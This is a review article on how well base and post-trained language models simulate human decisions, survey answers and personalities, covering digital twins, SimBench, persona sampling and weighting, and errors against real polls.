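In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In these games, people divided a sum of money, decided whether to buy from a seller who might be lying, negotiated a price, or played one of two standard games of cooperation and coordination ten times.

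At each decision, the model read the rules and the history so far. The researchers divided the probability it gave to one choice, such as "accept", by the total probability it gave to all the permitted choices, and correlated the results with what people did. They excluded a pair of models from a type of game if either model put too little probability on the permitted choices, or if neither predicted people even moderately well. In the remaining comparisons, base models predicted people better 213 times and worse 22 times.

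The prompt format explains only part of the base models' lead. The lead was almost 10 to 1 when base models received plain text and post-trained models received the chat format their developers trained them on. It shrank to 5 to 1 when both received plain text, and to 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. Giving both models a selfish or an emotional persona hardly helped the post-trained ones, which still lost at least 94% of comparisons.

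The result reversed when there was no history. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32, and they also won the first rounds of negotiation and persuasion by smaller margins. But from the second round of bargaining onwards, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also won 57 to 14 on 2,416 games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

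Shapira and colleagues think post-training shifts a model's predictions towards normative behaviour, what people ought to do morally or by the textbook. That helps when people behave that way. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. In games with several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and repay favours, and raters are less likely to have rewarded a model for some of these behaviours.

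The reversal is evidence against the simpler explanation that post-training just damages models, because then post-trained models should have lost everywhere. But it doesn't show that a preference for norms is the only cause. Training data contains many discussions of one-shot games, so post-trained models may do well partly because the problems are familiar. Also, the people in the multi-round games were playing against language models, in most cases without knowing it, and they might have treated human opponents differently.

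### Why assistants lead on SimBench

SimBench, by contrast, tests predictions about a whole group. Instruction tuning raised the scores of most large models and lowered those of most small ones:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
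| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |

The benefit of instruction tuning also depended on how much people agreed. *SimBench* measures disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, with a correlation of −0.94, and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 when there are two possible answers. This suggests that instruction tuning is most likely to hurt on the divided questions that pollsters often care about most.

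The researchers then estimated how much of instruction tuning's overall effect came from narrower predictions. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11 on average, and each point of entropy corresponded to 15.6 points of score, so narrowing lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Its other effects added about 6.5 points, for a net gain of 4.7. They attribute the 6.5 points mainly to better instruction-following.

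The comparison behind that attribution changes both the model and the method, because SimBench uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for assistants. When the researchers also used token probabilities for instruction-tuned models, every model they tested scored much lower, and many fell far below zero. Some of the 6.5 points may therefore come from asking for percentages, which only works well with a model that can follow the request.

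SimBench's results also give some support to Ziaei's suspicion of supervised tuning. Supervised tuning lowered OLMo-2-32B's score from 15.9 to 11.3, and training on people's preferences between responses then raised it to 19.8. The 13B model's score fell from 13.8 to −20.5, then rose to 9.4. The 7B model's score, however, fell at both stages.

### Answering as a person or estimating a percentage

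*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks directly by giving both to the same models. In the first, called emulation, the model answers each question 100 times, each time as one participant, and the researchers count the answers. In the second, called estimation, the model estimates what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The study used 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, and covered Americans in general and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

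For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already stated an attribute, such as being a Democrat. The post-trained models were told to answer as a person with that attribute. Neither group saw the answer options, and another language model sorted their free-text replies into the survey's categories. The table gives the average total variation distance (TVD) from the human answers, so lower is better. A uniform guess scores 0.271.

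| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better at emulation in all three pairs, and post-trained models were better at estimation in two. Post-training can evidently leave a model able to estimate how opinion divides while making it worse at reproducing that division in its answers. The post-trained models' replies to a given question were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in their word pairs as the base models' replies were, even though the researchers sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, which makes output more random.

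Although the base models did better than the post-trained ones, they beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons by TVD. By Wasserstein distance, which counts a near miss as a smaller error, they beat it in 20 of 21, so their wrong answers were usually close to the right ones. They also preserved the differences between groups better. Their simulated groups differed about 70% as much as the real ones, while the post-trained models' groups differed about twice as much as the real ones.

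Grief-Albert and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the replies are alike. Post-training gives a model a single assistant character, so a model playing a Republican may in effect be an assistant playing a Republican, and the same assistant would play every other simulated person. But the replies would also be alike if the model had become less random without taking on such a character, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

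The distinction between emulation and estimation explains much of the conflict between SimBench and the other studies. It cannot explain why post-trained models did better on lotteries and one-shot games, because Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities throughout. Psych-201 also contains risky choices, yet base models did better on it in every domain.

Two differences might explain this. A Psych-201 transcript includes the person's earlier choices, which a base model can use to infer how that person behaves, while each lottery was presented to the models on its own. The scoring also differed. If 70% of people choose the first option in one problem and 30% do in another, a model that predicts 95% and 5% gets the order right, and correlation does not penalise its overconfidence, but log-likelihood does. Scoring the same lottery predictions both ways would show how much the choice of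 measure matters.

### Using a base model in practice

A base model won't reliably follow an instruction to be a 40-year-old nurse, so the researcher has to write text that such a person would naturally continue. Interview transcripts work reasonably well. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, 79% to 87% of the base models' replies were usable. For a choice between fixed options, the prompt can end partway through a structured record, where the decision belongs. When Shapira and colleagues replaced this ending with a looser one, the probability of a permitted choice fell from about 90% to below 10%.

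Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain why continuing a text can amount to simulating a person. They treat a base model as a persona mixture model, a blend of all the speakers who might have produced the text so far:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

A language model behaves as if it first sampled a speaker who fits the conversation so far, including the speaker's beliefs, mood and goals, and then sampled that speaker's next utterance. If the prompt says only that the speaker is a Democrat, millions of people fit, and two runs may produce two quite different Democrats. Fewer people fit if the prompt includes a life story or a sample of a real person's conversation. To keep one simulated person consistent, the researcher has to add each new fact the model produces about that person to the prompt before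 asking the next question.

Kang and colleagues tested seven pairs of models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, on conversations from five collections. They compared the models' utterances with human ones using MAUVE, a measure that approaches 1 when two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. For three of the collections, one from Reddit and two of chats with AI systems, they report that base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower.

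In a travel-planning task, each simulated user had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other party opened with a greeting, the human and the base model returned it, while the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Instruction-tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

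Base models sometimes go off topic, and in a long conversation they can lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate utterances and an instruction-tuned model selects the one that best fits the conversation, without rewriting it. They tested it on conversations in which people make bookings and enquiries, comparing the order in which speakers make requests, give information and so on. For sequences of three turns, the tandem's divergence from human conversations was 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the larger base models and 0.32 to 0.39 for their post-trained versions. Its MAUVE scores and variety of wording were close to those of base models.

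The selecting model should reject candidates that make no sense in the conversation but keep those that are merely unhelpful. Selecting for helpfulness can make refusals far too rare. Suppose the base model refuses an offer 40% of the time, as people do, and writes eight candidates, and the selecting model always picks an acceptance if there is one. The simulated person then refuses only when all eight candidates are refusals, which happens less than once in a thousand times (0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0007).

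Ziaei tried another way to combine models, mixing the answers of an assistant trained on survey data with those of a model without that training. On held-out data, this raised the ratio of simulated to human spread from 0.51 to 0.62, but the simulated spread was still far too narrow.

Neither kind of combination solves the problem of excess knowledge. A base model is trained on encyclopedias and textbooks, so it has trouble simulating someone who doesn't know what they contain. It reproduces many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them, according to Kang and colleagues. Base models can also produce abusive text. A study of online moderation may need such text, but the output needs a filter if real participants will read it.

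### Matching the model to the task

For predicting the percentages in an opinion survey, the best choice is a strong assistant that estimates them directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average TVD of 0.142 on the Pew questions, far better than any of the smaller models with either method. General knowledge seems to matter here. Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

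Small models are a poor choice for estimation. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) reports that three recent models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were poor at giving well-calibrated percentages. Even the best model in that study did much better on familiar questions. Its estimates were worth 75 real respondents on questions that pollsters had asked repeatedly, but only 28 on questions they had asked once.

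A base model is the better starting point if the simulation needs individual respondents with their own words and a realistic range of opinions. It is also the better starting point for user simulators, though a tandem model may be better still.

Base models also look preferable for repeated bargaining and other interactions with a history, but Shapira and colleagues only gave the models a real history and asked for one decision at a time. In a full simulation, the agents' own choices become the history, so errors can build up, and a base model's tendency to drift may do more harm than in those tests.

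A post-trained model is a reasonable default for predicting which options will be more popular in a single decision without a history, such as a one-shot game or a choice between lotteries. If the aim is to reproduce how many people choose each option, the researcher should first check the spread of the model's predictions against human data, because predictions can correlate well with human choices and still be much too extreme.

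Only the companies that make frontier models can compare them with their base versions, so it is unclear whether the same trade-off holds for those models. The widening gap in the Qwen models gives no reason to expect the trade-off to disappear. A researcher who needs individual agents and can only use a frontier assistant should at least test it against a smaller open base model on the same held-out human data.

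## Modelling particular individuals from interviews and questionnaires

Most digital twins run on an ordinary assistant model and differ from one another only in the text about the person in the prompt. Results differ on how much that text improves predictions. In one study, agents built from two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers. In another, each twin was given a person's answers to more than 500 questions, but the twins predicted new answers hardly better than a model with no information about the person. The two studies used different baselines and scores, and their test questions differed in how closely they resembled the material in the prompts.

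### How researchers build a twin

A researcher collects a person's answers, usually through a questionnaire or an interview, and sets some of them aside. The researcher puts the rest in the model's prompt with an instruction to respond as this person would. The model then answers the questions whose answers were set aside, or new ones that the person also answers, and the researcher compares its answers with the person's. The model's weights don't change, so one model can simulate thousands of people.

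The person's answers can go into the prompt word for word or as a summary. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) compared the two in *Synthetic Personalities*, using 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. They simulated each person from up to 728 answers and basic demographics, then tested the simulation on 183 other questions. With all the answers in the prompt, the word-for-word version was more accurate for each of the three models they tried, by up to 10 percentage points. Summaries lose detail. For example, one participant chose the lowest of six points, "does not apply at all", when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take her attention away. In the summary, this became a plain statement that she does not get annoyed. But the word-for-word prompts were nearly three times as long.

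Letting the models reason before answering left accuracy about the same. It raised the correlation across people slightly for two of the three models, but answers took 3 to 21 times as long.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, following an existing protocol covering life stories and views on society, and generated follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview,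 and their consistency between the two sessions provided the human ceiling.

The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and its interview agents reached 85% of the human ceiling on the GSS. The current revision uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares five kinds of agent. Accuracy here is the share of exact matches on 150 GSS questions.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
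| Everyone gets the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographics | 60.4% |
| Agent with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Agent with both interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview agents scored 69.4 against a ceiling of 79.5, which is 87% of the ceiling, but always guessing the most common answer reaches 75%. Interviews closed half of the gap between that guess and the ceiling, interviews and survey answers together closed two-thirds, and demographics closed only about a twentieth.

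Park and colleagues estimate that an interview contains the explicit answer to about one scored question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Much of the interview seems redundant for this purpose, since the agents still matched 67.1% of answers when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

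Adding interviews and survey answers did not help the agents predict choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they act when money is at stake.

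Outsiders cannot rebuild these agents, because the researchers have not released the interviews. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### The Columbia mega-study

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) presented Twin-2K-500, a questionnaire dataset open to other researchers, in *Marketing Science*. It covers 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 145 minutes answering 500 questions in four waves. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The others cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known biases and willingness to buy products. The twins built from these answers reached a promising accuracy of about 72%, or 88% of the human ceiling, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the same people. The study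 did not compare the twins with agents given only demographics.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The 164 outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share misinformation and views on luxury goods. Each person's twin, normally GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt, completed the same questionnaires. The journal version (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, *Science Advances*, September 2026) reports the same results.

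| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers came from the model itself, before it had any information about the person. Adding demographics helped a little, and the difference in accuracy between demographics and the full profile was small enough to be chance. The full profile did improve the correlation, though only to a level that accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. (The correlation without any personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

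Peng and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how correlation can rise without accuracy improving. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographics-only agents might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point for each person, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

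The result depends little on the choice of model. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, and Centaur. The original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the highest correlation of any set-up, 0.232. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer makes a person look good.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five distortions. They had preregistered the outcomes and the use of correlation, but not the baselines or the distortions, so the distortions need to be tested again on new data.

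One distortion, called insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too alike. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average distance was 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no personal information and 0.252 from the answers of the people they represented. Any cautious predictor would be expected to give answers that vary somewhat less than people's. If predictions from a profile can reach a correlation of only 0.2 with people's answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error would have a fifth of the human standard deviation.

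Stereotyping is the tendency to answer as a typical member of a demographic group. The full twins' answers differed from those of demographics-only agents by only 0.132, so adding several hundred of a person's answers changed the predictions little. This small difference is weak evidence by itself, because two predictions from the same model share its errors and neither contains the noise in a real person's answers. But the full twins were also barely more accurate than the demographics-only agents, which suggests that the extra information had little useful effect.

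Representation bias means that twins fit some people better than others. In the mega-study, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) also reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Part of the difference may arise because people who answer less consistently are harder to predict. In the interview study, the combined agents' accuracy differed between education groups by 2.7 percentage points, while the participants' own consistency differed by 3.5.

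The twins also showed ideological biases. They were more willing than their human counterparts to accept hiring by algorithm, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and were more inclined to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. These biases do not correspond closely to a left-right political divide, so a check for partisan bias could miss them.

Hyper-rationality, the last of the five, covers excess knowledge and a lack of ordinary biases. Twins tended to give perfect answers to factual questions that people got wrong. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which people come to prefer an option after someone adds a similar but worse one. But they did share people's tendency to stick with a default option, strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had memorised the published finding.

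Zhang and Ma found similar results with other models. They used six models to create twins and gave them 16 tests of bias for which Twin-2K-500 has human results. Five of the models reproduced between 5 and 7 of the effects. In one test, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because harm from acting seems worse than harm from doing nothing. Those five models' twins refused it less than 10% of the time. The newest DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 effects, so the problem may be shrinking, at least for well-known tests.

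The current version of the interview study includes a reply to the mega-study, testing several of the same distortions on its own participants. Agents given only demographics gave the same answer as a generic agent on 75% of GSS questions and the same answer as the person on only 61%. When agents were given interviews and survey answers, they matched the generic agent on 64% and the person on 73%. The standard deviation of their answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human value, and they matched the person slightly more often than they matched a demographic prediction. Detailed information about a person can therefore overcome much of the sameness and stereotyping, at least on the GSS, but it did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games.

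### Why the studies leave such different impressions

The main accuracy figures use different scales. Park and colleagues count only exact matches on the GSS, so random answers score 35%. Peng and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, so random answers score 62.9%. The mega-study's 74.8% therefore reflects much less knowledge of the individual than the interview agents' 69.4%, even though it is higher.

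How good the results look also depends on which baseline a study emphasises. The figures of 85% and 88% of the human ceiling are given without a baseline, while the mega-study mainly compares its results with those of a model that has little or no personal information. Against the same kind of baseline, the interview study still finds a gain of about 9 points over a model given only demographics, compared with 0.2 points in the mega-study.

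Another part of the contrast comes from how the two studies calculated correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, while their own study correlated them across people for each question. Correlations across questions tend to be much higher, as they were for the twins of Ana, Ben and Cara. On the Big Five personality traits, for instance, the interview study's demographics-only agents had a correlation of 0.73 with the participants, yet their average error was as large as if they had given everyone the sample's mean scores.

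The gap in accuracy over demographics remains, and it seems to depend most on how closely the profile relates to the test questions. The 2025 version of the mega-study objected that nobody outside the interview study could tell how much its interviews overlapped with the test. Park and colleagues have since checked all 54,694 pairs of interview and GSS questions and removed 27 GSS questions that were too similar, so copied questions are an unlikely explanation. But the interviews and the GSS still share many topics, including work, family, religion and politics. A personality test and a set of reasoning problems provide much less information about whether someone would share a particular news article.

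Comparisons with conventional machine learning support this explanation. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model for each new outcome, using other participants' profiles and their actual answers to the question. Even with training data from 650 people, the predictions had a correlation below 0.29. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, yet they matched the correlation this method achieved with about 180 people. In the interview study, a similar method given demographics and other survey answers reached 72.6% on the GSS, compared with 72.8% for the best agents. In both studies, the language model came reasonably close to what a conventional method could extract from the profile, which suggests that the mega-study's profiles contain little about its questions.

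The German twins fit this pattern too. Their correlation across people reached 0.59, compared with 0.197 in the mega-study, also calculated across people. In a direct comparison using one of the models, the full profile beat an empty one by 10.8 percentage points, against 1.4 in the mega-study. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the panel carries more information about individuals per question. The test questions were also randomly selected from the same survey, and more than half concerned migration, housing or employment. Someone's other answers about their home or job make the next one much easier to predict. These results are relevant to a company filling gaps in its customer records, but they are weaker evidence that the twins could predict reactions to something new.

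### Short personas in laboratory experiments

If the content of the profile matters this much, a few background facts should do little to help a model predict behaviour in a psychology experiment. Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201 by placing a short mock interview before each participant's transcript and measuring whether it helped the model predict that person's responses. The interview gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available.

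The effect, in Cohen's d, ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, which is practically zero. It was about as small for base models as for instruction-tuned ones, and it stayed small even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

The test is hard for personas because, by the middle of an experiment, the transcript already contains dozens of the person's own choices, which probably predict the next choice better than nationality or education does. The profiles also contained much less information than a two-hour interview. The result is a good reason to doubt that a short persona makes a model behave like a particular person, but it does not contradict the interview agents' success on the GSS.

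### Whether twins' personality scores mean the same thing

Twins could match people's answers fairly well and still have a different personality structure, meaning that their answers to different questions correlate differently. People's answers to a Big Five questionnaire tend to fall into five groups, one each for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists compare this structure between two populations in stages. If the same questions group together in both, the questionnaire has configural invariance. If each question is also as strongly related to its trait in one population as in the other, it has metric invariance. Without metric invariance, a one-point difference between two twins may not mean the same as a one-point difference between two people.

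Zhang and Ma ran these tests on twins from four models, varying the information in the prompt. Gemma-4-31B reproduced the five groups in every condition, while the other three models did so in only some. No set of twins achieved metric invariance with people. For more than half of the questions, the link between the question and its trait differed in strength between twins and people, and it was often stronger in the twins.

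The twins were often too consistent. A real person can worry constantly but stay calm in an emergency, while an anxious twin is more likely to be anxious in both situations. Park and colleagues found something similar in social attitudes. The average absolute correlation between pairs of GSS questions was 0.12 for people, 0.36 for agents given only demographics and 0.21 for agents given interviews and survey answers. A psychologist who tested a draft questionnaire on such twins would probably find it more coherent than if they had tested it on people.

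Human data does not always follow the theory either. In a second dataset, Zhang and Ma found that people's own answers did not separate cleanly into five groups, so twins whose answers did would have been less like real people.

Simulated personality scores can also have a low average error without capturing individual differences. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to predict people's questionnaire responses, in some tests from text those people had written and in others from their actual Big Five profiles. Many of the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. This can produce a small error when most people are near the average, but the predictions fail for people with unusually high or low scores, for whom individual information matters most.

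### Choosing the right information

Giving a twin more information has diminishing returns. With the German data, the last quarter of the answers added little. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the questions by how much people's answers varied, expecting those with the most variation to be the most useful, but random selections of the same size did just as well.

Selecting information by its relevance to the task is more promising. When Zhang and Ma kept only the information most relevant to the Big Five, their twins performed nearly as well as with the full profile. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that learns which of a person's survey answers to use for each kind of prediction. On Twin-2K-500, replacing the full transcript with this selection raised the share of exact matches from 57.3% to 62.3% in one survey wave and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another,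 for people and products the system had not seen. The model was GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that may be worse than a frontier model at picking out the relevant answers from a long transcript.

Another approach adjusts the twins' answers after they are generated. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) reports that this raised the correlation for new people by 18% to 176% across six ways of building Twin-2K-500 twins. These are relative gains from a low starting point, so an 18% improvement on a correlation of 0.20, for example, would bring it only to 0.24.

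For a new project, the choice of questions probably matters more than the length of the questionnaire. Park and colleagues paid each participant 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of tests, and they warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth the cost if the agents will answer questions about exercise. For choices involving money, they suggest adding records of what people do, because their agents' errors in the economic games stayed the same however much participants had told the interviewer.

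## Representing a population and its subgroups

Simulating a population requires the right mix of personas and accurate answers from each one. Survey researchers have standard methods for getting the mix right, but getting accurate answers is harder. A simulated sample can come within a few points of national opinion while being much further off for subgroups of the population.

### Drawing and weighting personas

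Argyle and colleagues based each simulated respondent on a real survey participant. A researcher without such records can draw personas from population statistics, such as a census. *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of this research, cites a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 could simulate a group's opinions from the group's demographic distribution alone. However, the method failed for some subgroups and sensitive topics.

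Drawing simulated people's traits separately can produce the wrong mix of trait combinations. Suppose half of a town's adults are under 45 and half have a degree, but most graduates are under 45. The table gives the real percentage of adults with each combination, followed in brackets by the percentage that separate draws would produce.

| | Degree | No degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 35 (25) | 15 (25) | 50 (50) |
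| 45 and over | 15 (25) | 35 (25) | 50 (50) |
| Total | 50 (50) | 50 (50) | 100 (100) |

A simulated population can match the real totals for age and education but still have too few young graduates. Suppose half of each population is under 45, but graduates under 45 make up 35% of the real population and only 25% of the agents. If 80% of these young graduates and 40% of everyone else support a new cycle lane, real support is 54%, but the simulation gives 50% even if every agent answers perfectly. Among the under-45s, it gives 60% instead of 68%.

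If a set of personas has the wrong mix, the researcher can weight it. Each persona's weight is

w = share of its group in the population ÷ share of its group among the personas

If 60% of the personas have a degree but only 35% of the population does, the researcher can give each graduate a weight of 0.58 and everyone else a weight of 1.63. The researcher could instead discard graduates at random until they make up 35% of the personas.

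The usual way to match several traits at once is raking. The researcher adjusts the weights to match the age groups, then education, then age again, until both match. Raking would not correct the table above, because its totals are already right. More generally, raking multiplies whole rows and columns, which leaves the odds ratio between the two traits unchanged. This ratio is (35 × 35) ÷ (15 × 15) = 5.4 in the real town, but 1 when the traits are drawn separately. The researcher therefore has to start from records of real people or weight to the population share of each combination of traits. Weighting by combination soon becomes impractical, since six traits with five categories each make 15,625 combinations, more than the number of people in most surveys.

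A researcher can draw each simulated person's numerical traits together from a distribution with the right correlations. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) did this for 300 simulated employees, using average Big Five personality traits from population norms and correlations between traits from published meta-analyses. A language model then wrote a portrait of each employee and an account of six working days. For the end of each day, 34 models rated the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense of safety.

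On average, the models got the direction of 84.3% of the known relationships right, such as more conscientious people being more engaged at work. Most also divided the variation realistically between lasting differences among people and day-to-day changes. But the models generally failed to reproduce the distribution of the ratings or how one person's ratings rise and fall together. Larger models were not reliably better at this.

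### What the model fills in

Researchers often ask a model to expand each simulated person's sampled traits into a backstory. The model then has to invent any details the researchers left out, and it may invent similar ones for everyone.

Even a very large collection of personas can be unrepresentative. *PersonaFactory* (2026) generated 795,743 personas, rejected those that failed a quality check, and then removed near-duplicates and personas from overfilled categories. That left 743,010, covering 177 countries. It balanced gender and attitudes to AI, and set quotas for each country. But the personas are younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than a representative population, and too many are students or technology workers.

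Weighting could correct the age distribution if the collection contains enough older people, but not a lack of variety among them, for instance if nearly all of them were enthusiastic users of technology. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, mention another approach, which builds population-aligned persona sets from social media data and substantially reduces population-level bias. But social media users are an unusual sample, so such a set still needs an outside source for its targets.

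### Right mix, wrong answers

Even a perfect mix removes only one kind of error. If a group g makes up a share w of the population and its true average answer is y, and the simulation has ŵ and ŷ instead, the error in the overall average is

Σ w(ŷ − y) + Σ (ŵ − w)ŷ

where both sums run over all the groups. Weighting can bring the second sum to zero. The first sum depends on how the agents answer, and it can be zero by luck if the errors for different groups cancel out.

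Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports a test in which the company surveyed 2,000 American adults and had a model predict each person's answers from that person's demographic traits. The simulated sample therefore had the same demographic mix as the real one, but it did not reproduce the human pattern of answers on either political or non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in such results, although its findings largely agree with those of researchers without that interest.

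Verasight's first study compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 simulated ones, weighting both samples identically. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the results. The simulation missed approval of President Trump and voting intentions for Congress by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and for Black respondents it reached 15 points on disapproval of Trump. GPT-4o mini did best, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5.

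Errors reached 30 points for some of the smallest groups, but sampling error in the human survey could account for part of that. If a survey reaches only 20 members of a group, the human percentage has a standard error of about 11 points. A sample of 1,500 would include about 180 Black Americans, giving a standard error under 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain an error of 15 points for that group.

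A later report, Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, shows how a total can hide errors within groups. The average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model pulled each party's answers towards an even split. For example, if the two parties are the same size and 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy, a simulation that gives 75% and 25% still gets the total right.

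### Flattening and stereotyping

A simulated group can be wrong in its average, in its variety, or both. Flattening means that members of a group answer too much alike. Stereotyping means that the differences between groups are too large. The variance of the answers separates the two:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Suppose two equally large groups rate a policy from 1 to 7. The human averages are 3.5 and 4.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.5. The simulated averages are 3 and 5, and the standard deviation within each group is only 0.5.

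| | Within groups | Between groups | Total | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 10% |
| Agents | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 80% |

The overall average is 4 for both people and agents, but group membership explains a tenth of the variation among people and four-fifths of it among agents. A researcher who checked only the total variance would see that the agents vary too little and might make them more random. That would restore some variety within the groups but leave the exaggerated gap between them.

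Flattening can also show in the options that agents rarely choose. In Verasight's first study, about 3% of people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did. Missing these answers hardly affects the totals, but on an unfamiliar issue, a campaign may most want to find the people who have no opinion.

The two problems are harder to separate with a yes-or-no question. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, but the simulation gives 95% and 5%, the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 90 and nearly all disagreement within each group has disappeared.

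Stereotyping can also distort the relationships that social scientists study. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article for campaign professionals, describes a comparison of simulated answers with those from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. In 48% of cases, a relationship estimated from the simulated answers differed significantly from the human one, and nearly a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. The model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Still, Argyle and colleagues had found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 for vote choice in the same family of surveys with the even older GPT-3, so a close match on one important question doesn't guarantee that the relationships among the others will match.

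### The Pew study

In September 2026 Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center published a test of whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

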